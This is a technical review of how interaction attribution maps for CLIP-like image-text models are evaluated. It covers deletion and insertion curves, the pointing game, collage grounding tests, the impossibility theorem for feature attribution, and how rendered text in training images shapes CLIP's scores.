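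The tests used radiology images and captions from the ROCOv2 dataset. For 128 short captions, Rymarski and colleagues measured how well the fitted values ranked the scores of masked inputs. Noun phrases and smart_depth did best, with median rank correlations close to 0.9. Their median adjusted R² was above 0.7. R² is the share of the variation in the scores that the fitted model reproduces, and the adjusted version subtracts a penalty for every extra value in the model.

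The deletion and insertion test checks whether the parts a map ranks highest change the score most. On short captions, smart_depth scored 0.79 (standard deviation 0.41) and the original tokens scored 0.73 (standard deviation 0.34). The difference is small compared with the variation between captions.

Captions of more than 30 words gave mixed results. With 50,000 masked inputs per explanation, the grouped versions had a much higher adjusted R², which was negative for two captions without grouping. The ungrouped version had more than 70 tokens and patches to fit, while smart_depth reduced the text to fewer than 15 groups. Grouping has a real advantage here, because a stable estimate takes fewer masked inputs when there are fewer players. But adjusted R² also penalises larger models, and the plain R² differed much less. If each version was tested on its own masked inputs, as the definition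 of the game suggests, the grouped versions also had an easier task, because they never had to predict the score for half a phrase.

On the deletion and insertion test, the original tokens did slightly better than grouped ones for long captions. Rymarski and colleagues suggest that the original tokens capture the model's scattered response to adverbs and background noise, which grouping deliberately leaves out. But if BiomedCLIP does respond to adverbs, a faithful map should show that response.

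The grouped maps are easier to read. For "CT angiogram with saddle embolus", much of the weight went to "angiogram", the type of scan, with both the original tokens and whole words. With smart_depth, most of the weight went to "saddle embolus". In another caption, the maps for the separate words of "the right kidney" didn't distinguish between the two kidneys, but the map for the whole phrase highlighted the correct one.

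A clear phrase map doesn't prove that the model combined the words. In the invented hot dog example, treating "hot dog" as one player would correctly give the sausage patch 0.6 for the phrase. A model in which "hot" and "dog" each added 0.3 independently would produce the same 0.6. Grouping the words treats them as a unit from the start, so a user who wants to know whether the model combines them has to measure their interaction first.

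The grouping also depends on grammar, which doesn't distinguish compounds from descriptions. Smart_depth joins "black" to "dog" just as it joins "hot" to "dog", so the map no longer shows what "black" contributed. *Follow the Flow* used a language model instead of a parser to find fixed expressions.

Parsers also make mistakes. Rymarski and colleagues swapped "left" and "right" in a caption about a breast nodule to test whether the map would change to match the false label. When "breast" was grouped with "left" or "right", the map highlighted the matching side of the image. But the parser, spaCy, had put "breast" and "nodule" in different groups, so the experiment couldn't show whether the map for the full phrase would have highlighted the side named in the caption or the nodule on the other side.

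## Testing whether a map describes the model

The usual way to test whether a map is faithful is to hide parts of the input and check whether the score changes as the map predicts. The papers that introduced integrated Jacobians and FIxLIP both report tests of this kind. Integrated Jacobians did well in their own paper's tests but poorly in most of the FIxLIP paper's tests.

### Removing the highest-ranked parts first

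In a deletion test, researchers remove the patches one at a time, from the highest value on the map to the lowest, and record the score after each step. If the map ranks the patches well, the score falls early. An insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the patches in the same order, so the score should rise early. The area under the curve of scores summarises the result.

Suppose an image has four patches, and removing all of them lowers its score from 0.30 to 0.10. Removing them one at a time in the order given by one ranking produces scores of 0.18, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.10, which add up to 0.51. A second ranking produces 0.29, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.10, which add up to 0.89. The first total is lower because the first ranking puts the important patches earlier.

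A dual encoder has two inputs, so Moeller and colleagues used conditional tests, which change one input and leave the other intact. They ran the tests on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions. The table gives the areas for OpenAI's CLIP model with 16-pixel patches. A lower area is better for deletion, and a higher area is better for insertion.

| | Patch deletion | Patch insertion | Token deletion | Token insertion |
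|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 16.33 | 24.43 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| InteractionLIME | 20.25 | 20.58 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| Interaction-CAM | 21.04 | 20.47 | 1.35 | 0.95 |
| Image-Text Similarity Map, output vectors | 23.97 | 16.24 | 1.15 | 0.99 |
| Image-Text Similarity Map, earlier layer | 20.91 | 20.60 | 1.30 | 0.92 |
| Random order | 20.47 | 20.47 | 1.31 | 0.96 |

For patches, only integrated Jacobians clearly beats a random order, with a deletion area 20% smaller and an insertion area 19% larger. InteractionLIME, Interaction-CAM and the earlier-layer products are all close to random.

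The output-vector version of the Image-Text Similarity Map does much worse than random, which means that it contains useful information. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that these maps are often reversed. Removing the lowest-ranked patches first produces the same images as inserting the highest-ranked patches first, in the opposite order. If the test uses the same blank content for removed patches and patches not yet inserted, reversing the ranking swaps the deletion and insertion scores. The reversed map would then score about 16.24 for deletion and 23.97 for insertion, almost the same as integrated Jacobians.

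A map can do this well without getting its patch-word pairs right, because the test uses only one value per patch. When the caption is left whole, the natural value to use is the patch's total over all the words. Swapping the values of "dog" and "sofa" at every patch would not change these totals or the result. The conditional test therefore supports the method's ranking of patches and its ranking of words, but not its division of the score among pairs.

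For caption tokens, integrated Jacobians and InteractionLIME score almost the same on the OpenAI model. Moeller and colleagues also tested a model trained first on LAION, a large set of image-text pairs from the web, and then on COCO. On this model, InteractionLIME did better than integrated Jacobians on tokens, with 4.05 against 4.32 for deletion and 9.89 against 9.26 for insertion. A random order scored about 7.5 on both. InteractionLIME fits its values to the scores of masked inputs, so the test measures something close to what the method estimates. On image patches with the same model, InteractionLIME was again near random, scoring 83.43 for deletion against 85.04 for a random order, while integrated Jacobians scored 65.94.

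### Predicting the scores of masked inputs

Baniecki and colleagues hide patches and tokens together. For each image-caption pair, they draw 1,000 random masks and compute the model's actual score under each one. They then use the map to predict each score by adding up the main effects and pair values of the visible patches and tokens. Their first measure is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual scores, which compares only their order. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the map puts all the masked inputs in the right order.

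The comparison uses ranks because most rival methods don't produce values on the scale of the score. A high rank correlation therefore doesn't show that a region with a value of 0.05 contributes 0.05 to the score. For methods that do estimate the score, the comparison also includes R².

Their second measure is the area between the insertion and deletion curves. For every size *k*, they look for the set of *k* patches and tokens with the highest predicted score and the set with the lowest. They then compute the model's actual scores for both sets and add up the differences:

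$$\text{area} = \sum_{k}\bigl[\nu(M_k^{\max})-\nu(M_k^{\min})\bigr]$$

As before, *ν* is the model's score when only the given set is visible. A random map has an expected area of 0. With a single-input map, the best set is the *k* parts with the highest values. With pair values, the best set of five parts may not contain the best set of four, because a word may be useful only together with a certain patch. Checking every set would take too long, so Baniecki and colleagues use their step-by-step search.

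In one photograph, a man and a child are smiling in a restaurant. Near the low end of the curve, FIxLIP hid the faces but kept the words "man", "child" and "smiling". These words no longer matched what was left of the picture, and the score fell below its level with everything hidden. A single-input method left the word "restaurant" visible, which kept the score near that level.

For each of two CLIP models, Baniecki and colleagues used the 1,000 COCO image-caption pairs that the model scored highest. The results therefore cover good matches and give little evidence about captions that fit badly, which users may most want explained. FIxLIP scored better than GAME, Grad-ECLIP and integrated Jacobians on the area between curves. It also found parts whose removal raised the similarity score, which the gradient methods did not. FIxLIP's results were weaker for models with more patches. Integrated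 Jacobians needs so much memory that it appears only in the curves for the model with 32-pixel patches.

The rival methods' rank correlations were around 0.5, and FIxLIP did better on every mask distribution when its *p* matched the one used for testing. Some of that 0.5 may reflect only how much each mask leaves visible. Random masks vary in this amount, and any map with mostly positive values predicts a higher score when more is visible, so such a map could get a positive correlation even if it doesn't identify which patches matter.

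### Why the two evaluations disagree

Baniecki and colleagues also tested whether a map links each object's name to the right part of an image containing several objects. Integrated Jacobians did poorly at predicting masked scores, but with four objects they scored 0.92 on this test, compared with 0.81 to 0.86 for the versions of FIxLIP and 0.25 for chance. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* later found the same order on two larger models.

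Baniecki and colleagues blame the poor curves on the missing main effects and within-input pairs. The dog example, with scores of 0.21, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.30, shows how much error this omission alone can cause.

Suppose a map contains only the interaction, with its correct value of 0.05. It predicts 0 for the three cases with something hidden and 0.05 for the case with both parts visible, so it can't rank the first three. Its rank correlation is 0.77, while a map that adds the correct main effects gets 1. For the area between curves, the map gives no basis for choosing between showing the patch alone and showing the word alone, so its average score is 0. Both measures penalize the map for the terms it omits, even though the value it contains is correct.

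A fairer test of pair values would remove those terms from the target. Let *P* be the visible patches and *T* the visible tokens. For any mask, one can compute

$$\nu(P\cup T)-\nu(P)-\nu(T)+\nu(\varnothing)$$

The constant, the main effects and all pairs within one input cancel out, leaving the joint effect of the visible patches and words. The pair values between *P* and *T* should add up to this effect. In the dog example it is 0.05, which matches the map. The test needs little extra computation, because the encoders have already processed the masked images and captions and only have to process a blank image and an empty caption as well. Neither group reports such a comparison, so the missing terms are a plausible but unconfirmed explanation. Another way to check this explanation would be to keep only the patch-token pairs in a FIxLIP map and measure how much its results worsen.

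Another possible cause is that the conditional tests compare patches only with patches and words only with words. FIxLIP's tests compare all of them together, so a map also has to get the balance between image and caption right. It may also matter that integrated Jacobians assigns its values at a late layer, while both groups' tests hide parts of the original input.

The measures also favour FIxLIP because it is fitted to the scores of randomly masked inputs, and the rank correlation then tests it on new masks from the same distribution, with parts hidden in the same way. This is similar to testing a regression on fresh data. The test is legitimate, and passing it matters if the user wants to know what happens when parts of the input are hidden. But the other methods were not fitted to these scores, so their lower correlations don't show that their estimates of other quantities are wrong.

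The same issue affects image maps in general. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, report that the best insertion and deletion results come from methods that search for the masks with the highest scores. They say this is because such a search "directly optimizes quantities aligned with faithfulness". In one of their examples, they explain a multimodal language model's wrong answer, and starting the search from a better set of regions raised the insertion area from 0.772 to 0.889 with the model unchanged. A method could in principle get the best results on these tests by finding good masks, without dividing the score among the parts at all.

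FIxLIP's results are good evidence that its maps predict similarity scores for masked inputs. They are weaker evidence that any single patch-word value is accurate, because every prediction combines many pair values and main effects, whose errors can cancel.

### Masked inputs are unlike the training data

All of these tests depend on masked inputs, which are unlike anything in the model's training data. This problem is especially serious for FIxLIP. If CLIP responds oddly to grey squares, FIxLIP fits that response and then scores better for it on a test that also uses grey squares.

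Baniecki and colleagues reduce the problem by raising *p*, but at *p* = 0.7 the masks still hide almost a third of the patches. This also doesn't solve the problem for the curves, which run from the full input to a completely hidden one whatever *p* is. In their results, *p* = 0.7 worked better over the first half of the deletions and *p* = 0.3 over the second. If realistic inputs matter, the beginning of a deletion curve therefore deserves more weight than its total area.

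Moeller and colleagues respond by swapping an object's name in the caption for another object's and checking that the score and the map value both fall. The sentence stays normal, which avoids strange inputs, but the test covers only the direction of the change for one word. Images are harder to edit this way, and the closest equivalent is the source-tag experiment by Lapuschkin and colleagues.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

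A more fundamental objection comes from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They proved that a large class of maps can be useless for predicting how a model responds when one feature of the input changes a little. The result covers methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output for the real input and its output for the reference. If there are several references, the average output counts.
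- A method is linear if it handles additive models one feature at a time. When the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the value it would get if its own function were the entire model.

Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

The problem appears even in a model with a single feature. Suppose the reference is 0, the actual input is 1, and the model's outputs are 0.1 and 0.3. Completeness requires the feature's attribution to be 0.2, whether the output is rising, falling or flat around 1. The attribution depends on the outputs at the two ends of the path, but the user is asking how the output changes near the actual input.

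The general theorem needs two conditions. The reference must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as a black image normally does. The family of possible models must also be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. When both conditions hold, every combination of local behaviour and map value occurs in some model in the family.

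Now suppose a user decides from the map alone whether a model has one kind of local behaviour or another. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability of correctly reporting that it is absent, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip has 0.5 for both, so the map can't guarantee anything better than guessing.

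This is a worst case over all models in the family, and the methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, three of them with images. They used the methods to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. The image experiments treated single pixels as features, which is a harder test than using whole patches.

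The theorem covers methods that give one value per feature, not per pair, but it still matters for integrated Jacobians because the heatmap for a phrase is an integrated-gradients map of the image for a fixed direction in the common space. If the image encoder is flexible enough to meet the second condition, two common readings of such a heatmap are unsafe. A positive value for "dog" at some patch doesn't imply that changing the patch slightly in one direction would raise the score, and a zero at a source tag doesn't imply that the score is insensitive to the tag. Bilodeau and colleagues use an example almost the same as the source tag, a watermark on an X-ray.

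FIxLIP's values are not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, but they may still answer such questions incorrectly. The theorem also doesn't cover the effect of replacing a patch with the reference, because the reference lies outside the neighbourhood. The good deletion results of integrated Jacobians therefore don't contradict it. Moeller and colleagues cite the theorem as a reason for caution, particularly about conclusions on what would happen if a feature were different.

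Bilodeau and colleagues' alternative is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose the output can change at most *L* times as fast as the feature, and the user wants to detect a change of at least *ε* in the output when the feature moves by up to *δ*. With *n* randomly chosen changes, a simple test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

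For *L* = 1, *ε* = 0.01 and *δ* = 0.05, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and a watermark of ten pixels takes roughly 20,000 runs to reach a sensitivity above 90%. A full search over a patch with hundreds of pixels is infeasible. But a user who suspects a source tag usually has a particular edit in mind, such as painting over it, and can run the image encoder once more to see how that edit changes the score.

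### Randomising the model

Another kind of test changes the model but keeps the input the same. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes two versions, both by Adebayo and colleagues. One replaces the trained weights with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer, and compares the maps before and after. The other trains a second model on the same data with shuffled labels. If the maps stay the same, they can't depend on what the model has learned. Some established methods failed, including guided backpropagation, an older gradient method whose maps often look sharp and convincing.

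*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls these checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative. Failing them is not always conclusive either. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) reports that the original tests ignored the signs of the values. Signs matter for interaction maps, whose values can be negative. The paper also reports that some methods seem to have failed because of the chosen task rather than because they ignored the weights.

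Nobody appears to have published a randomisation check on interaction maps. Moeller et al. and Baniecki et al. don't report one, and *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* mentions such tests only in its review of earlier work. Both main methods would probably pass the basic version, because they compute their values from the model's derivatives or scores. If randomising the weights changes those, the values must change too.

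The map could highlight the same image regions even if the encoder's weights were random. Such an encoder may respond more strongly to a dark dog on a pale sofa than to the sofa, and the map would then still highlight the dog.

For a dual encoder, randomising only the text encoder would be more informative. With integrated Jacobians, this would change the token vectors but leave the patch vectors unchanged. If the map for "dog" still singled out the dog, the highlight would come from the size of the dog's patch vectors, not from anything the model had learned about the word.

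## Testing whether words are matched to the right objects

A faithful map can still link a word to the wrong part of the picture. To test for grounding, researchers compare maps with boxes people drew around objects, combine several pictures into one image, or swap an object's name in the caption.

### The pointing game

The most common test is the pointing game. For each test case, the researcher makes a map for an object's name and finds the patch with the highest value. The map counts as a hit if that patch lies inside the box around the object, and pointing-game accuracy is the percentage of hits. Pointing-game energy uses more of the map by measuring the share of its positive values that falls inside the box.

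The two measures can disagree. Suppose an image has six patches, a dog's box covers three of them, and two methods give these values for "dog":

| | Inside the box | Outside the box | Result | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Map A** | 0.03, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.04, 0.02, 0.02 | Miss | 50% |
| **Map B** | 0.05, 0, 0 | 0.04, 0.04, 0.03 | Hit | 31% |

Map A puts more of its weight on the dog, but it misses because its highest patch is outside the box.

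Moeller and colleagues ran the pointing game on COCO, on Flickr30k (another set of captioned photographs), and on Hard Negative Captions (HNC), whose captions follow a fixed subject-predicate-object pattern. They included an object if the caption mentioned it, it was the only one of its class in the picture, and its box was larger than one patch. This gave about 3,500 image-caption pairs from COCO, 8,000 from Flickr30k and 500 from HNC. They left the caption whole and made each map from the tokens that named the object. The table gives the results for OpenAI's CLIP model with 16-pixel patches.

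| | COCO accuracy | COCO median energy | Flickr30k accuracy | Flickr30k median energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 79.0% | 72.3% | 72.1% | 64.4% |
| Interaction-CAM | 54.6% | 38.6% | 51.4% | 33.5% |
| Image-Text Similarity Map, earlier layer | 38.1% | 29.8% | 37.4% | 29.5% |
| InteractionLIME | 34.9% | 27.9% | 33.1% | 25.8% |
| Image-Text Similarity Map, output vectors | 21.4% | 18.1% | 23.3% | 19.5% |

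On HNC, integrated Jacobians had an accuracy of 65.0% and a median energy of 57.0%.

All five methods explain the same model, so the differences between the rows come from the methods. The maps from the output vectors are often reversed, so their 21.4% doesn't mean that CLIP usually fails to find the object. The results also depend on the model. With integrated Jacobians, OpenAI's version with 32-pixel patches reached 69.1% on COCO, and models trained on other data scored even lower.

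Only 35.7% of the integrated Jacobians maps on COCO had more than 80% of their energy inside the box. Moeller and colleagues report that middling values often come from maps that extend beyond the object to its surroundings, such as a tennis court. The object's boundary in the map may differ from the one the annotator drew, or the model may link the object's name to the setting, and energy alone can't distinguish these cases.

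The selection rules exclude any object that shares its class with another object in the picture, so a good result doesn't show that the model can tell which of two dogs a caption describes.

### Four pictures in one image

Baniecki and colleagues designed a test of whether a map links each of several words to the right object. They joined four photographs, for example of a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball, into a two-by-two collage. The caption starts as "banana" and gains one name at a time until it lists all four objects. They used ten object classes with 50 images each, and ten combinations of four classes, which gave 500 collages for each caption length.

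For every named object *k*, the score counts positive values between the word and its own picture as correct. It also counts negative values between the word and the other three pictures as correct:

$$\text{recognition}=\frac{\sum_k\left(E^{+}_{\text{in},k}+E^{-}_{\text{out},k}\right)}{\sum_k\left(E_{\text{in},k}+E_{\text{out},k}\right)}$$

Each *E* is a sum of absolute values. A plus or minus sign means that only positive or only negative values are included, "in" refers to the object's own picture, and "out" refers to the other pictures. If the values for "banana" are 6 on the banana, 1 on the cat, −2 on the tractor and −1 on the ball, the correct values contribute 6 + 2 + 1 = 9 out of a total of 10, so the score is 0.9.

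These are the average scores for the CLIP model with 32-pixel patches:

| | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAME | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, *p* = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

GAME and Grad-ECLIP fail regardless of what the model does, because they give each patch a single non-negative value. If that value counts for every word in the caption, it can be correct for only one of them. The highest possible score is then 0.5 with two objects, 0.33 with three and 0.25 with four, and the results are close to these limits. Shapley values can be negative, and a negative value on the banana is correct for "cat", "tractor" and "ball". This can raise the score even though the map doesn't distinguish between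 the words.

Baniecki and colleagues give 0.25 as the score of a random map, which is right for maps with only positive values. A map with random signs would score 0.5, because half of its values on the correct picture would be positive and half of its values elsewhere would be negative. Integrated Jacobians and FIxLIP still score well above 0.5, which is the fairer baseline for methods that produce negative values.

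### The same test on newer models

*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* repeats the collage test with a new set of ten classes. Its meta-attributions turn a single-input map into a separate map for each word. In tests with four objects on the CLIP model with 16-pixel patches, this raised GAME's score from 0.25 to 0.90 and Grad-ECLIP's from 0.25 to 0.84. Integrated Jacobians scored 0.86 and FIxLIP 0.79. On the much larger MetaCLIP-2, GAME scored 0.86 and Grad-ECLIP 0.80 with meta-attributions, compared with 0.86 for integrated Jacobians and 0.75 for FIxLIP.

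With a single object, MaskCLIP improved the most, from 0.30 by itself to 0.86 with meta-attributions. MaskCLIP compares the caption's vector with a vector for each patch, taken from the last attention layer. When the caption is one word, the meta-attribution is the map for that word minus the map for an empty caption, a subtraction similar to the one in CLIP Surgery. MaskCLIP's maps therefore already contained information about the object's location, but it was hidden by values that appear whatever the text is. MaskCLIP's values are not shares of the similarity score, so a high score on this test is not evidence that a map is faithful.

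Conclusions about SigLIP 2 can depend heavily on the choice of method. With four objects, integrated Jacobians scored only 0.48 and 0.46 on two SigLIP 2 models, about as well as random signs. On the same models, FIxLIP scored 0.80 and 0.88, and the meta-attributions scored between 0.80 and 0.91, so the problem is probably with integrated Jacobians, at least as applied here. There are two possible explanations, both untested. SigLIP 2 has no class token and uses a separate attention step to combine the patch vectors, so the layer and reference inputs that work for CLIP may not suit it. Large reference terms could also reverse the signs of many values.

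SigLIP 2 scored higher than CLIP when Baniecki and colleagues compared them using FIxLIP. With four objects, SigLIP 2 scored 0.89 and CLIP 0.85 in the versions with 32-pixel patches, and 0.87 and 0.82 in those with 16-pixel patches. They left out combinations with "goldfish" or "ipod" for the SigLIP models, whose tokenizers split these words. They conclude that interactions explain SigLIP 2 more faithfully than CLIP. SigLIP 2 may also ground words better, since its developers trained its image encoder on regions. But integrated Jacobians ranks the two models in the opposite order, so neither ranking alone is good evidence about the models.

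### Negative values for the wrong object

Negative values between a word and the wrong picture improve the score on the collage test. Moeller and colleagues looked for such values in ordinary photographs. They selected COCO images with at least two classes of object, each of which appeared once, and computed the value between each object's name and each object's box. The value was positive in 97.1% of cases for the object's own box and negative in 65.6% of cases for another object's box. They conclude that CLIP models can lower the similarity score for mismatches as well as raise it for matches.

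The large difference between the two boxes is good evidence that the maps depend on the word. If the dog's patches had high values for every word, "ball" would have a positive value there too. However, an object with a negative value for one word can still make the whole caption fit better. If the caption is "a cat and a dog", and the cat's box has a value of 0.06 with "cat" and −0.02 with "dog", the cat still contributes 0.04 in total. The caption is also correct, so the negative value doesn't indicate an error in it. The value for the other object was not negative in about a third of cases, and Moeller and colleagues often saw positive values in scenes such as kitchens, where certain objects usually appear together.

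Moeller and colleagues then tested hard negative captions, which replace one object with a plausible alternative that isn't in the picture, such as "cat" for "dog". The HNC captions were generated automatically, and the researchers wrote about 100 more by hand for COCO images. For each original caption and its hard negative, they compared the similarity scores, and then the values between the original or replacement name and the box around the real object.

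| | Score fell | Value for the box fell |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| HNC | 89.1% | 74.1% |

The HNC results imply that in at least 15% of pairs the score fell but the value for the box did not. The drop in those pairs must have come from elsewhere, possibly from the other words in the caption. Changing "a dog on a sofa" to "a cat on a sofa", for example, can also change the values for "sofa". A map that shows only the replaced word can miss these changes.

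Because the image stays the same, the test shows whether the object's patches fit the correct name better than the wrong one, but not whether they fit the correct name better than the rest of the picture does. The pointing game makes that second comparison.

### Predicting where people look

In the gaze study from the first section, Shankar and colleagues tested whether a verb like "eat" shifts a map towards the cake before the word "cake" appears in the sentence. The scenes came from a 1999 experiment by Gerry Altmann and Yuki Kamide, and each shows a person and four objects.

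Shankar and colleagues marked a box around each object and added a margin of one patch. After removing the negative values and rescaling the rest, they subtracted the average share of the other objects from the target's share. The table shows how much larger this difference was for verbs like "eat" than for verbs like "move":

| Model | Advantage of "eat" before the noun | Advantage at the noun |
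|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, base size | 0.262 | −0.007 |
| OpenCLIP, base size | 0.227 | 0.055 |
| OpenCLIP, large, trained on DataComp | 0.263 | 0.115 |
| OpenCLIP, large, trained on DFN | 0.318 | −0.034 |

OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation of CLIP. The advantage was statistically significant before the noun in every model, but not at the noun in any of them. In the combined analysis, it fell significantly, from 0.267 before the noun to 0.033 at the noun. When each model was analyzed separately, the drop was significant in only one.

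The researchers tested whether the text alone could explain the result by using only CLIP's text encoder to compare the sentence so far with the objects' names. This gave a small, non-significant advantage in the same direction. A program that predicts which parts of a picture attract attention can't produce the effect, because it doesn't use the sentence.

The result depends on how the values are processed. Without any rescaling, none of the four models showed the effect. When Shankar and colleagues kept the negative values but shifted all values so that the lowest was zero, three models showed it. They tried four treatments and based their main results on the one that worked best. Given that choice and only 18 scenes, the result is less certain than the significance tests suggest. Discarding negative values as unreliable, as Shankar and colleagues do, also conflicts with the evidence about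 mismatches. Moeller and colleagues treat the same kind of values as a sign that the model recognises the wrong object.

In one scene, the best model's map favoured the woman over the baby after "the woman will bathe", which fits the reading that she is bathing herself. In another, the map didn't favour the fish after "the chef will slice", or even after the sentence had named the fish. The study reproduces the direction of a published effect but doesn't compare the maps with individual eye movements.

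### How easy the boxes are to hit

A hit can happen by chance. If a box covers 40% of an image, a randomly chosen patch has about a 40% chance of falling inside it, and a uniform map has an energy of 40%. When the main object is usually near the middle, a method that always points to the centre could score even higher without using the caption.

Moeller and colleagues don't compare their pointing-game results with a random or centre-point baseline. InteractionLIME can serve as a rough substitute, because its ranking of patches was close to random in their deletion tests, and it still hit the COCO box in 34.9% of cases. Integrated Jacobians scored much higher, at 79.0%, but part of that score probably comes from boxes that are easy to hit.

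Researchers can measure the role of chance by testing boxes in the wrong place. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, did this for medical models that answer questions about chest X-rays. The same controls can be used for CLIP, but the results don't carry over because these models generate text and are not dual encoders. For 637 X-rays, they measured how much the MedGemma model's strongest attention values overlapped with the radiologists' boxes and with control boxes. The overlap was 0.037 for the real boxes, 0.042 for shifted ones, 0.048 for boxes of random size and 0.052 for boxes placed far away. The real boxes had the lowest overlap, which someone looking at a few well-chosen heatmaps would probably miss.

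They also ran the pointing game on 643 X-rays with outlines of the abnormal areas, and repeated it after shuffling the data. Heatmaps from an image classifier trained on chest X-rays hit the outline in 37.5% of cases, and in 25.0% after shuffling. The difference was statistically significant, so the heatmaps did contain information about location, but judging them by the raw hit rate alone would greatly overstate their accuracy.

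A shifted box is the same size as the original but is often further from the centre. Pairing each box with a map from a different image would be a stricter control for CLIP, since it also accounts for maps that are always strongest in the middle. Interaction maps can also be tested with a different word from the same caption. If the map for "sofa" hits the dog's box as often as the map for "dog" does, the hits are weak evidence that the map depends on the word.

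A hit that isn't due to chance may still not be due to the object. A box around a bicycle includes some of the wall behind it, and a box around a bottle may contain a printed label. The collage test is less strict because it counts the whole quarter of the image as correct, so the map gets full credit even if the model links "tractor" to a ploughed field in the same quarter.

A miss is just as hard to interpret. It may mean that the model relies on something else, that the method describes the model badly, or that the box is too tight. Running several methods on the same image can help, as it did with SigLIP 2. A more direct check is to hide the whole box and run the model again. For a dual encoder, this check can use the four-score difference from the first section, computed for the box and the word. If hiding the dog lowers the score more when "dog" is in the caption than when the word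 is masked, the model uses something in the box together with that word, even if the map misses the box.

Sadanandan and Behzadan ran a similar check by hiding each of 256 patches in turn and recording how the model's answer changed. For MedGemma, patches with more attention tended to have slightly less effect on the answer, with a rank correlation of −0.098. The correlation for LLaVA-RAD was positive, at 0.137, but that model gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so its attention was correlated with effects that were close to zero. Any such check on CLIP should therefore report how much the score changed as well as whether the map predicted the change. The check also can't separate the contents of a box, since hiding a bottle hides its label too.

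## When the matched region is written text

Baniecki and colleagues illustrate FIxLIP with a picture whose caption mentions a doll suspended between two parking meters. The strongest interaction in the map is between the word "doll" and a patch that reads "dollar". They say one could call the model "right for the wrong reasons".

The region with the strongest single link to a caption word may not contribute the most to the score. The contribution of a doll that covers ten patches is split across ten values, while a short printed word can fit in one patch. To compare the two, a user would have to add up the values of all the doll's patches. The example therefore shows that the lettering interacts with "doll", but not that it contributes more than the doll does.

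The link also doesn't prove that the model read the text, in the sense that its score depends on which letters the picture contains. Replacing "dollar" with "carpet" in the same size and colour would test this. If the score stayed the same, the patch would matter for some other reason, such as an association between parking meters and the rest of the caption.

A partial match like "doll" and "dollar" is plausible. In *Less is More*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show a picture of a duck that CLIP recognised correctly until they added the word "goose" to it. With the word added, the model could even confuse the picture with "goase", a meaningless string whose tokens resemble those of "goose".

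### Why training rewards reading

If a training photograph shows a book cover and its caption contains the title, recognising the title's letters may be the easiest way to pick the right caption out of the batch.

Such pairs are common on the web. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran a text-recognition program on nearly two billion images from the LAION-2B training set and found rendered text in 54.6% of them. About 61% of the images with text, or a third of the whole dataset, had at least one of the rendered words in their caption. These matches had to be exact, so the counts miss words that the program misspelled.

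Lin and colleagues then painted over the text with colours from the surrounding pixels and measured how OpenAI's CLIP model with 32-pixel patches scored each image against its original caption. As a control, they painted over areas shaped like text regions from other images.

| Image | Average score |
|---|---|
| No rendered text | 0.322 |
| Rendered text, unedited | 0.336 |
| Words shared with the caption removed | 0.299 |
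| Control for the row above | 0.334 |
| All text removed | 0.297 |
| Control for the row above | 0.326 |

Removing the words that also appear in the caption lowered the score by 0.035 compared with the control. Removing the rest of the text as well made almost no further difference, so the effect comes mainly from the shared words. For some images, removing the text raised the score. A watermark or a name printed on a bag can make the caption fit the image less well.

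The average drop may be smaller for image-caption pairs in general. LAION's creators used an OpenAI CLIP model to discard pairs that scored below 0.28, and some of the remaining pairs probably passed only because of the text in their images. The filter may also have increased the amount of caption text repeated in the images. In LAION-2B images with text, an average of 28% of the caption's words also appear in the image. In Conceptual 12M, whose creators didn't filter with CLIP, the figure is 16%.

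Lin and colleagues also drew single words on blank backgrounds and compared each image with the same word as a caption. OpenAI's model gave these pairs an average score of 0.317, about the same as the average for text-free LAION photographs and their real captions. A version of CLIP trained on LAION-2B gave them an average of 0.368.

To test whether repeated words cause this behaviour, the researchers trained small models on selections of three million pairs and tested them on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. A vision transformer trained on a random selection classified 13.1% of the photographs correctly. Training on images that all contained text but shared no word with their captions gave 13.2%, so text alone did no harm. Training on captions whose every word appeared in the image reduced accuracy to 1.3%, though these captions were also shorter, which may account for some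 of the fall.

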